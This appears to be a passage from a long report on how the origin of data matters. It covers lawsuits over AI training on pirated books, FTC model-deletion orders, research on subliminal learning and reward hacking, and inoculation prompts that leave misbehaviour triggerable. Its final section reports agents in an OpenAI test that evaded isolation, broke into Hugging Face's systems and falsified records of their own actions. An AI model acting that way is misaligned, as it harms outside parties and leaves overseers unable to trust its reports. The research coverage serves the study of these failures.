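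Meta replies that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. This extends Chhabria's reasoning a long way. He excused the downloads because Meta meant to train a model, but the strangers who received its uploads presumably wanted to read the books. In September a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over records of the commands its employees typed on the servers it used for torrenting. A former Meta researcher has since testified that he used BitTorrent to download Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Meta disputes his account, according to Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*.

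In June 2026 the thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair use ruling (MediaPost, *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training*, 2026). Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that they argued judges had already disagreed on a new question. As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have ruled on his decision or Alsup's.

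The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also builds language models, has faced a similar suit from a group of authors since March 2024, and it too argues that training on books is fair use. *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) describes a new complaint that the authors filed on 24 November 2026, based partly on NVIDIA's internal documents. They allege the company uploaded pirated books while downloading them and did not fully prevent sharing afterwards. They also allege it passed pirated books to the software company Adobe in a project involving 250 million pages, some from shadow libraries. Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026) notes that the authors have no direct knowledge that their own books were among those uploaded or shared. No court has ruled on these allegations.

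In October, NVIDIA told the court that its lawyers had disclosed another download, made after July 2024, when the suit was already under way (PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026)).

### Which reasons the courts acted on

Neither judge thought piracy made the books less useful. Meta wanted them because they are long, consistent and well written, and their source did not change that. The evidence reason therefore played no part in either decision.

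Alsup's ruling rests mainly on the claims of copyright owners. The download violated their rights whatever Anthropic did next, and the settlement pays them and requires Anthropic to destroy the files. But it covers only books with a standard identifying number that someone had registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. An author whose publisher never registered her book may have suffered the same copying, yet she gets nothing from the settlement and would have to sue separately. The payment also compensates authors after the fact for copying they had not agreed to. The authors who sued Meta said they would have been open to licensing their books for training, but nobody had asked them.

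Deterrence better explains the size of the payment. At $15 a copy, the 482,000 books would have cost about $7 million, so Anthropic is paying roughly 200 times the price. The range of damages also depends on the copier's state of mind, much as American judges consider how flagrant police misconduct was. The settlement is fifteen times what Meta considered spending on licences, which should make licensing look cheaper to the next developer, but it is small compared with the $460 billion or more that Meta expected to earn from generative AI over ten years. Chhabria also considered deterrence, but wanted evidence that Meta's conduct had encouraged piracy.

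He came closer to the complicity reason when he asked whether Meta had "propped up" the shadow libraries. Like Gardner, he looked for a causal contribution to someone else's wrong. Downloading a book cannot have helped LibGen copy it in the first place, but uploading it can help the next person get it. The remaining claims against Meta and the new ones against NVIDIA are about this kind of help.

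No developer has yet had to give up a model because it was trained on pirated books. Even the writers who sued Meta never asked for a preliminary order requiring it to retrain Llama without their books.

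## Orders to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to destroy models because the companies broke the law in getting or using the training data. This remedy, called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy both the data and what it built with them. It goes further than the exclusionary rule, which bars only certain uses of evidence, because nobody can use a deleted model for anything.

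### The FTC's orders

The first order, in November 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica, a consulting company that profiled American voters for political campaigns. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Phillips describes how the company worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher who had a Facebook app. They paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their Facebook data. Half the participants refused to share at first, so the survey added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifying information. The app collected their Facebook IDs anyway. It took data from about 250,000 to 270,000 users and from 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had never used the app.

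Kogan used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted people's personalities from the Facebook pages they liked. He could then score the respondents' friends, who had not taken the survey, and match the scores with voter records. If Cambridge Analytica had deleted only the Facebook data, it could have kept the algorithm and the scores.

The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to delete the data and everything it had derived from them "in whole or in part", including "algorithms or equations". The company had to do this within ten days of the order taking effect, except for material that authorities needed it to keep, and confirm the deletion under oath. But it had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and did not contest the case, so the order probably had little effect on it.

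Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *The Deletion Remedy* that the company misled users about whether they could keep their pictures out of its face-recognition training. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. In May 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete those people's photos and videos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads (Digiday, *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*). The order covered anything developed "in whole or in part" from the users' data, so Everalbum had to delete the models even though it had mixed the uploads with public datasets.

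The FTC used nearly the same wording in March 2022 against Kurbo, a weight-loss app from the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had unlawfully collected children's information. Similar orders followed in 2023 against the school software company Edmodo and the camera maker Ring. Ring had to destroy customers' recordings and any models it had developed by reviewing and labelling them, unless deletion was "technically infeasible". In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete customers' photos and videos, and any models derived from them, after its face-recognition system misidentified customers as criminals. Rite Aid's is the only case here in which the evidence reason also supported deletion, because the system's results were unreliable.

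The antivirus company Avast sold browsing data after telling customers that its products would block tracking. In 2024 it had to delete the models and software it had developed from the data. The most recent deletion orders Wilf-Townsend lists are the January 2025 orders against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, which traded in location data.

The FTC has not always asked for models to be deleted. In 2019 it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but let the company keep the algorithms it had trained on that data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented partly for this reason. In 2023 the FTC charged Amazon with using children's voice recordings to train its Alexa assistant and deceiving parents about deleting them. Amazon could no longer use the deleted recordings to build or improve models, but it kept the models it already had.

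The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but doesn't require anyone to delete anything. Commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the settlement that people view data and algorithm deletion as "the more extreme measures", though he considered all options still available, provided the remedy solved the problem (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Law360).

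In a case that did not involve deletion, the FTC set aside its own order barring Rytr, an AI writing tool, from offering to generate customer reviews. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the agency found no legal violation in its original complaint and thought keeping the order would unduly burden AI innovation.

The outside company in the OkCupid case was Clarifai, which sells face-recognition technology. Its founder asked for the photos in 2014, when some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. If it trained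 the models soon after it got the photos, it may have benefited from them for more than a decade.

### What deletion achieves

The main argument for model deletion is that destroying the data does not end the harm. Models sometimes reproduce their training data, and researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training text from ChatGPT. A model can also infer private facts, such as health or sexual orientation, even about people whose data it was not trained on. Cambridge Analytica's algorithm made such inferences about tens of millions of Facebook users. The legal scholar Tiffany Li uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for what remains in a model after its training data are deleted.

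An order to delete the model should also deter companies better than an order to delete only the data. Companies usually collect data to build something, so a company that keeps the model keeps most of what it wanted, and can use the model to help train the next one. A large enough fine could deter just as well, but regulators find it hard to put a price on lost privacy. The FTC also has limited power to take money. Reuters notes that the agency could not issue penalties for the violations in the OkCupid case, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not let it make companies give up past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion is still allowed under this ruling because it takes no money and only prevents future use.

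These arguments rest on deterrence and on the claims of the people in the data. As with the image datasets, complicity also matters when a company deploys a model that continues to expose people.

### Wilf-Townsend's objection

Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this but objects to the words "in whole or in part". He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item in the training data is enough to require deletion of the whole model. The rule applies regardless of how much the item contributed, whether the developer knew about it, or what the model is worth.

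He thinks the orders so far were plausibly fair, since models like Everalbum's seem to have got most of their value from the unlawful data. Large language models are different. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By his calculation, the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of that. If using Shakespeare, or even one 500-word blog post, had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require OpenAI to destroy a model that people mostly use for unrelated tasks, such as writing code or translating documents.

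Model deletion is a less established remedy than its name, "algorithmic disgorgement", implies. In ordinary disgorgement, a wrongdoer gives up the profit attributable to the wrong, which courts estimate using detailed rules. Deletion requires no estimate, so a private litigant with a tiny claim could threaten a company's main asset and demand a settlement unrelated to any loss. This risk matters more now that private parties are asking for deletion. The New York Times, for example, has asked a court to order the destruction of every GPT model trained on its articles.

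Wilf-Townsend says judges should first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is appropriate. If not, judges should consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law, how much harm the model would continue to cause, and whether a less drastic remedy, such as filtering its outputs, would work. He compares an innocent developer to someone who accidentally builds a few inches over a neighbour's boundary. Courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land, but they are less forgiving if the builder knew.

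His test is harder to apply when many people have small claims. Any one novel adds almost nothing to a language model, so each novelist would lose on proportionality, yet a model trained without any novels might be much worse. He acknowledges a similar problem with harm and suggests handling it through class actions. Because the problem also affects value, a judge's answer may depend on how many novelists have joined the suit.

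### A worked example

Suppose two companies each have a model worth $200 million, and a model's value is proportional to the amount of data used to train it. If unlawfully obtained data make up 0.1% of the first company's training data and 90% of the second's, they account for $200,000 of the first model's value and $180 million of the second's.

If the companies have to delete their models and can't afford to build new ones, each loses $200 million. If they have to pay in proportion to the value they gained, the first loses $0.2 million and the second loses $180 million. They could also delete the models and retrain on their lawful data. The first company would spend $49.95 million to get a model worth $199.8 million, leaving it $50.15 million worse off. The second would spend $5 million to get a model worth $20 million, leaving it $185 million worse off.

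| Remedy | Loss with 0.1% unlawful data | Loss with 90% unlawful data |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion without a replacement | $200 million | $200 million |
| Proportionate payment | $0.2 million | $180 million |
| Deletion and retraining | $50.15 million | $185 million |

Retraining costs the first company about 250 times what it gained from the unlawful data, but costs the second only slightly more than it gained. This difference illustrates Wilf-Townsend's objection, which holds even though an FTC order lets a company retrain on lawful data.

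The comparison changes if regulators catch only one offender in ten. An order to delete and retrain then deters too little when a company depends on the unlawful data. The second company expects to lose about $18.5 million from such an order, against a gain of $180 million, so it still profits from breaking the law. The order deters far too much when the data hardly matter, as with the first company, which expects to lose about $5 million for a gain of $0.2 million. Multiplying the proportionate payment by ten would correct for the low chance of being caught, but the second company would then owe $1.8 billion, which it probably could not pay.

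A small part of the training data can account for most of a model's value. A developer might train a general model further on a small set of stolen medical records, and customers might pay mostly for what the model learned from them. Payment also leaves the model in use, so if the first company's 0.1% consisted of medical records that users could extract, paying $0.2 million would not protect the patients.

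### Models trained on other models' outputs

Deleting one model may achieve little if a developer has already used its outputs to train another. Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang's *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* addresses this problem by adapting the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine to copyright. An author who sues for copying normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. If a developer trains a model on novels, filters its outputs to remove recognizable passages, and trains a second model on the rest, the second model may never produce anything similar enough to a particular novel for its author to win.

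Their rule would apply only after a court had found that the first model's training infringed copyright and was not fair use. They cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as an example, in which a court in Delaware ruled in 2025 that a company had unlawfully used a competitor's case summaries to build a legal search tool. The plaintiff would then have to make an initial showing that the newer model was "principally derived" from the infringing one, for instance because it learned largely from that model's outputs.

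The court would then presume that the newer model was tainted unless its developer proved otherwise. Mukherjee and Chang justify this by pointing out that only the developer has the training records. American patent law shifts the burden of proof in a similar way when the holder of a patent on a manufacturing process cannot tell which process a rival used.

The developer could rebut the presumption by showing, with records of the model's training data, licences and earlier versions, that it was not built on unlawfully obtained data. It could also show that it had retrained the model from scratch on lawful data or used machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Independent auditors would have to test any claim of unlearning. If the developer failed, the court could order it to pay royalties, disable part of the model, or stop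 using the model for as long as it would have taken to build one lawfully, and would order the model destroyed only in exceptional cases.

Mukherjee and Chang liken these defences to the independent source and attenuation exceptions in criminal procedure. A clean lineage resembles an independent source, but under their proposal distance from the original wrong would not weaken the taint, although it can in criminal cases. A model five generations removed from the infringing one would still be tainted if each generation principally derived from the one before, unless someone had actively purged it. They want this result because a developer could otherwise escape liability by adding generations.

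The proposal's main weakness is that the plaintiff has to establish the model's ancestry before the burden shifts. Mukherjee and Chang say that these training pipelines make direct forensic detection practically impossible. They would accept tests that infer training data from a model's behaviour as supporting evidence only, because such tests are sometimes wrong. The plaintiff would mostly depend on documents that the defendant must hand over during a lawsuit, and would first need enough evidence to reach that stage. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which may help, but a general summary will not necessarily identify which model wrote which text.

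The presumption could penalize an honest developer that kept poor records but never tried to hide copying. Suppose that chatbots wrote a tenth of the web pages a developer collects and that it has no record of which ones. It may be unable to prove that none came from an infringing model, and the presumption would then apply if a court treated a tenth as a material portion. Large companies would find the records easier to keep, although Mukherjee and Chang expect standard certificates for clean datasets to reduce the cost.

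Mukherjee and Chang's rule might also rarely apply. The two California judges who ruled on pirated books in 2025 both held that training was fair use, and a settlement such as Anthropic's leaves no final ruling on infringement for later plaintiffs to rely on. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat a model as a poisonous tree if its developer trained it on pirated books from a permanent library. They cite Judge Alsup's ruling for this, but he rejected the fair use defense only for the library.

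### The European answer

At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, it concluded that the answer depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it.

In the Board's first scenario, a developer trains a model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and the same developer uses it. Regulators have to decide case by case whether the lack of a legal basis for the training also makes the later use unlawful. If the developer relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing those interests against people's rights, the unlawful training counts against the developer.

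In the second scenario, the model retains personal data but a different company deploys it. That company should check whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. How thoroughly it should check depends on the risk to the people in the data. Unlike the majority's test in the British torture case, this gives the company a reason to ask about the model's history.

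In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. European privacy law no longer applies to the operation of an anonymous model, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. If the deployer collects new personal data, such as users' questions, regulators judge that separately.

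The third scenario makes sense if the aim is to protect the people in the data, since the model no longer reveals anything about them. It is a weaker deterrent, because a developer could train a model unlawfully, anonymize it and keep nearly all of its value. However, the Board still allows regulators to punish the original training with a fine or, where proportionate, an order to erase the dataset or the model itself.

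The definition of personal data has since become more favourable to some companies. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for the organization that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. A business that licenses a model might now argue that the model is anonymous in its hands, even if the developer could extract people's data from it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed putting a similar definition into legislation and confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI.

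### Datasets that stay in use

Creators often withdraw datasets after criticism, without being ordered to. In 2022 a German nonprofit released LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web. Developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 3,000 entries appeared to link to images of child sexual abuse, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. The nonprofit took the list down and released a cleaned version the following August.

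People who had already downloaded the original list, or a model trained on it, still had their copies. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of that model from a popular download site in August 2024, but other people's copies remained online.

The suspected entries made up less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, so a test based only on their share of the model's value would give no reason to delete anything. The argument for withdrawing the models depends on the harm to the children in the pictures and on the risk that the models would help people make more such images. Wilf-Townsend's test allows for this by including continuing harm, but the example shows why a judge should consider more than the share of value.

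In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million face photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke University withdrew surveillance footage of people on its campus. In 2021 Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found that researchers were still using both through copies and derived datasets. A researcher who downloads a derived dataset under a different name may not know that the original was withdrawn.

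Deletion orders are less effective for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Wilf-Townsend points out that an order telling Meta to delete its Llama model would not bind the people who hold the millions of other copies. But refusing to order deletion for that reason would reward a developer for having spread the model widely.

Even a model that was never open can be used to make other models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody outside Clarifai knows whether its deleted models survive in some form through licensing or derived models. The FTC's Cambridge Analytica order partly addressed this problem by requiring the company to provide a sworn list, with addresses and phone numbers, of everyone with whom it had shared the Facebook data or anything that originated from them.

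## Training data that passes every filter but keeps the effects of its origin

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, and they can inspect every item before using it. Experiments since 2025 show that the source of training data sometimes matters even after a thorough check, because a model can pick up a preference, a skill or a habit of cheating from data that show no obvious trace of it. In the example of the nurses' average salary, by contrast, an independent check removed nearly all the reason to care which agent had supplied the figure.

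These experiments concern only the evidence reason, specifically whether the origin of data helps predict what a model will learn from them. Most of the experiments involved no theft or rule-breaking, so their data are not tainted.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They took two copies of a language model, told one of them, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the other copy, the student, on those numbers, and it came to name the owl as its favourite animal.

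Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals. They gave the teacher a standing instruction to love a particular animal (one began "You love cats"), then asked it to add random three-digit numbers to lists such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest. The student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, trained on these replies without seeing the instruction, then answered 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. It mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves.

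The student learns the teacher's attitude to a topic as well as the topic itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares teachers that love something with teachers that hate it. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

The trait can also be more worrying than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher to cheat in a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the state of the board. The teacher then wrote 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on the lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers. However, the students learned to match the probabilities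 the teacher gave to its 32 most likely choices at each point, which a developer who had only the text could not do.

In another of their experiments, training on text alone was enough to transfer a skill. A teacher model trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the researchers filtered out anything about counting letters or spelling. Fine-tuning a student model on the answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A second student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%.

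### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. In their account, if teacher and student start out identical and the teacher then changes slightly, a student that takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs will generally shift in the same direction as the teacher did. This holds even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

A model with two parameters shows why. It multiplies each of its two input numbers by the matching parameter and adds the results. The teacher and student both start with parameters (0, 0), and some earlier training moves the teacher's to (1, 0). The teacher's trait is its answer to the input (1, 0), which is now 1 instead of 0.

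The student trains on a different input, (1, 1). The teacher's output is 1 and the student's is 0, so training adjusts the student to reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of the step, the student's parameters change by

0.1 × (1 − 0) × (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1)

The student now outputs 0.1 for the input (1, 0), which it never trained on. Its second parameter has also changed, although the teacher's did not. If training continues on (1, 1), the student reaches (0.5, 0.5), where it matches the teacher exactly on that input and has half of the trait.

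Other inputs give a similar result. If d is the teacher's change, here (1, 0), and x is the input, the student's first step moves it in the direction of d by

0.1 × (x · d)²

where x · d is the amount by which the teacher's change affects its output on x. A square cannot be negative, so no input moves the student in the opposite direction. An input such as (0, 1), on which teacher and student already agree, has no effect.

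For a real network this holds only approximately, and only near the common starting point. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the theorem covers the student's first step but does not guarantee that later steps will continue in the same direction. The two-parameter model also doesn't show why a common start matters. Each of its parameters always does the same job, so the student would approach the teacher from any starting point. In two large networks that began with different random values, the same parameter may do unrelated jobs, so a student that copies the teacher's outputs need not recreate the change that produced them.

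Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They used a small image network with thirteen outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits using the first ten. The student started with the same values and was trained only to copy the teacher's other three outputs on images of random noise. It still identified 55% of handwritten digits correctly on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%.

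The student's steps pointed slightly towards digit recognition about 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student still copied the three outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the tiny pull the theorem describes caused the learning, at least in this small network.

A student that shares its teacher's starting point does not always pick up the teacher's errors. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then taught the teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. The students copied only the teachers' outputs for digits. Two convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on practically none of the confusion, while a narrow network of a simpler design passed on about 40% of it. In terms of the two-parameter model, the convolutional students were training on inputs like (0,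 1).

### How far the effect reaches

Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested that the effect needs a shared starting model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Using small research models called Pythia, they trained many student models on numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal. They then counted the students that became more likely to name the animal than every student in a control group. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting values and had read their original training text in a different order, 19% met it, and the typical gain was less than one point.

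Transfer through numbers therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is usually much weaker without one. The largest gain between the unrelated Pythia models was 61 points, so a developer cannot rule out a strong effect. But the strongest of these results often came after training long enough to damage the student's general grasp of language, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

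Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile even between copies of one model. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when they removed the standard prompt it had trained with. The effect also vanished when they adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small model when they adjusted all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

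Some traits don't transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Adding this shift to an untrained copy of the model usually made it favour the animal too. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs it did not, and students did not learn to love those animals from numbers either.

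### Honest answers to a dishonest prompt

In the experiments with numbers, the teacher had the trait that the student acquired. But a model can also learn to cheat from answers that contain no cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) is about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The researchers gave the model GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special exception for it. The prompt told the model to do this if necessary and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. The model cheated 28% of the time.

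The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem using a prompt that encouraged cheating, then used an automated judge to keep only honest ones. They checked these by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, leaving 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on the honest answers without that prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they kept the prompt in the training data, it cheated less.

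They attribute the increase to the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. In half of the reasoning passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In one passage it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct program anyway. When the original prompt is removed, training rewards the model for having such thoughts without the instruction that led to them.

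To see whether this was subliminal learning, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more when the prompt was left out than when it was kept in, so the effect did not depend entirely on a shared starting model. A reviewer who read the reasoning would have had some warning, although seven of ten randomly chosen examples looked innocent. The researchers did not test whether the effect disappears if a model trains on the programs alone. They thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheated at the time.

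Ordinary filtering is still worthwhile, since Wang (2026) reports that even a small fraction of cheating examples in fine-tuning data can teach a model to cheat.

### Giving a model permission to cheat

A team at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when training rewarded a model for cheating on programming tasks, the model also misbehaved in other ways. They found that telling the model during training that cheating was allowed changed what it learned. This technique, called inoculation prompting, does not stop the cheating. The idea is that an assistant that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so rewarding it does less to encourage dishonesty elsewhere.

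This is close to the reverse of the experiment with honest answers, where removing an invitation to cheat from the prompt made training on those answers increase cheating. In this case, adding permission to cheat reduces the damage from rewarding it. Both results show that what the model learns from an answer depends partly on the prompt that comes with it, so a reviewer who reads only the answer cannot tell what its effect will be.

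But inoculation can leave the bad behaviour dormant. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on code with security flaws, using a prompt that described the model as a malicious assistant. The models later behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could also trigger misbehaviour. This happened less when the model trained on its own answers or on data that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic probably used the technique.

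A newer version of the technique has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a model an invented word to mark situations where misbehaviour was acceptable. The model misbehaved at a rate of 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine.

The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating paired with an inoculation prompt. Its rate of misbehavior was 7%, about the same as an untrained model's. When they added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only a fifth of the data showed cheating, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%. A developer who tested the cheating examples and the clean examples separately would have missed this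 increase.

### What origin can predict

A check makes the source of data irrelevant only if it tests for what the developer wants to know. A developer who finds no owls in a list of numbers still doesn't know how training on the list will change a model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that Cloud and colleagues tried several ways of finding the trait in the data, including asking another language model to look for it, and none worked. Someone who knew that the numbers came from an owl-loving copy of the same model could have made a fair guess about the effect of training on them.

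A developer could also test the model after training, which is a more direct check, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful conversation and code with security flaws. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the model was told to format its answers like Python code. A company that gets only the finished model cannot inspect the training data, but if it knew the data included flawed code, it would know to test the model with prompts that look like programming.

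The relevant history is which model produced the data, under what instructions, and how closely that model is related to the one that will train on them. As with pirated books, whether anyone gave permission does not affect what the model learns. Numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls would have the same effect with or without a licence. Knowing the origin also adds little when the developer only wants to look up a fact and can check it, and usually when the data are lists of numbers from an unrelated model.

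Better inspection could make origin less important. The trait must leave some statistical pattern in the numbers, or the student could not learn it from them. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number about as often, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in some of the Pythia models. But earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models, so counting the numbers will not always reveal the pattern. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from the numbers. The method also works on datasets that barely change the student, so finding an instruction does not show that the data will have an effect.

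An accurate record of who or what produced the data can also be misleading. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment that used no teacher. The researchers took lists from an ordinary random number generator and estimated how much each number would push a small Llama model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained the model on the lists but skipped the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest the other way. The model's rate of choosing the elephant rose from 17% to 80%, while skipping the same share of numbers at random barely changed it. A record that gave the source as a random number generator would have been true, but to be useful as a warning it would also have had to say which numbers the training skipped and how the researchers chose them.

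## AI agents that reach correct answers by forbidden means

During a security test that OpenAI was running in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents already had correct answers but continued because they expected a grader to reject any answer reached by the wrong method. This case differs from the earlier ones because the AI systems themselves, rather than judges, editors or regulators, took into account where a result came from.

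### The Hugging Face incident

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, that flaw does not lead to the flag.

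OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they had worked out the correct flags from published information about the test, including flags for tasks that nobody could solve by permitted means.

The agents did not think this was enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check how an agent got its flag as well as whether the flag was right. They expected the grader to look for the first place the flag appeared in an agent's record, so they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by a forbidden route. They spent the next few days trying to make forbidden answers look like permitted ones, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the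 transcripts contain small falsified passages.

OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the grader the agents feared did not exist, and they could have received full marks by submitting what they already knew. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Unlike the nurses' average salary, a flag has no use in itself. It mattered to OpenAI only as evidence that its agents could exploit the flaw. A flag obtained another way is just as correct but isn't evidence of that skill. The evidence reason therefore applies here even though a computer can verify the flag perfectly, because that check doesn't show whether the agent exploited the flaw. A grader that looked only at flags would have recorded successes on impossible tasks.

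### A taint that nothing could remove

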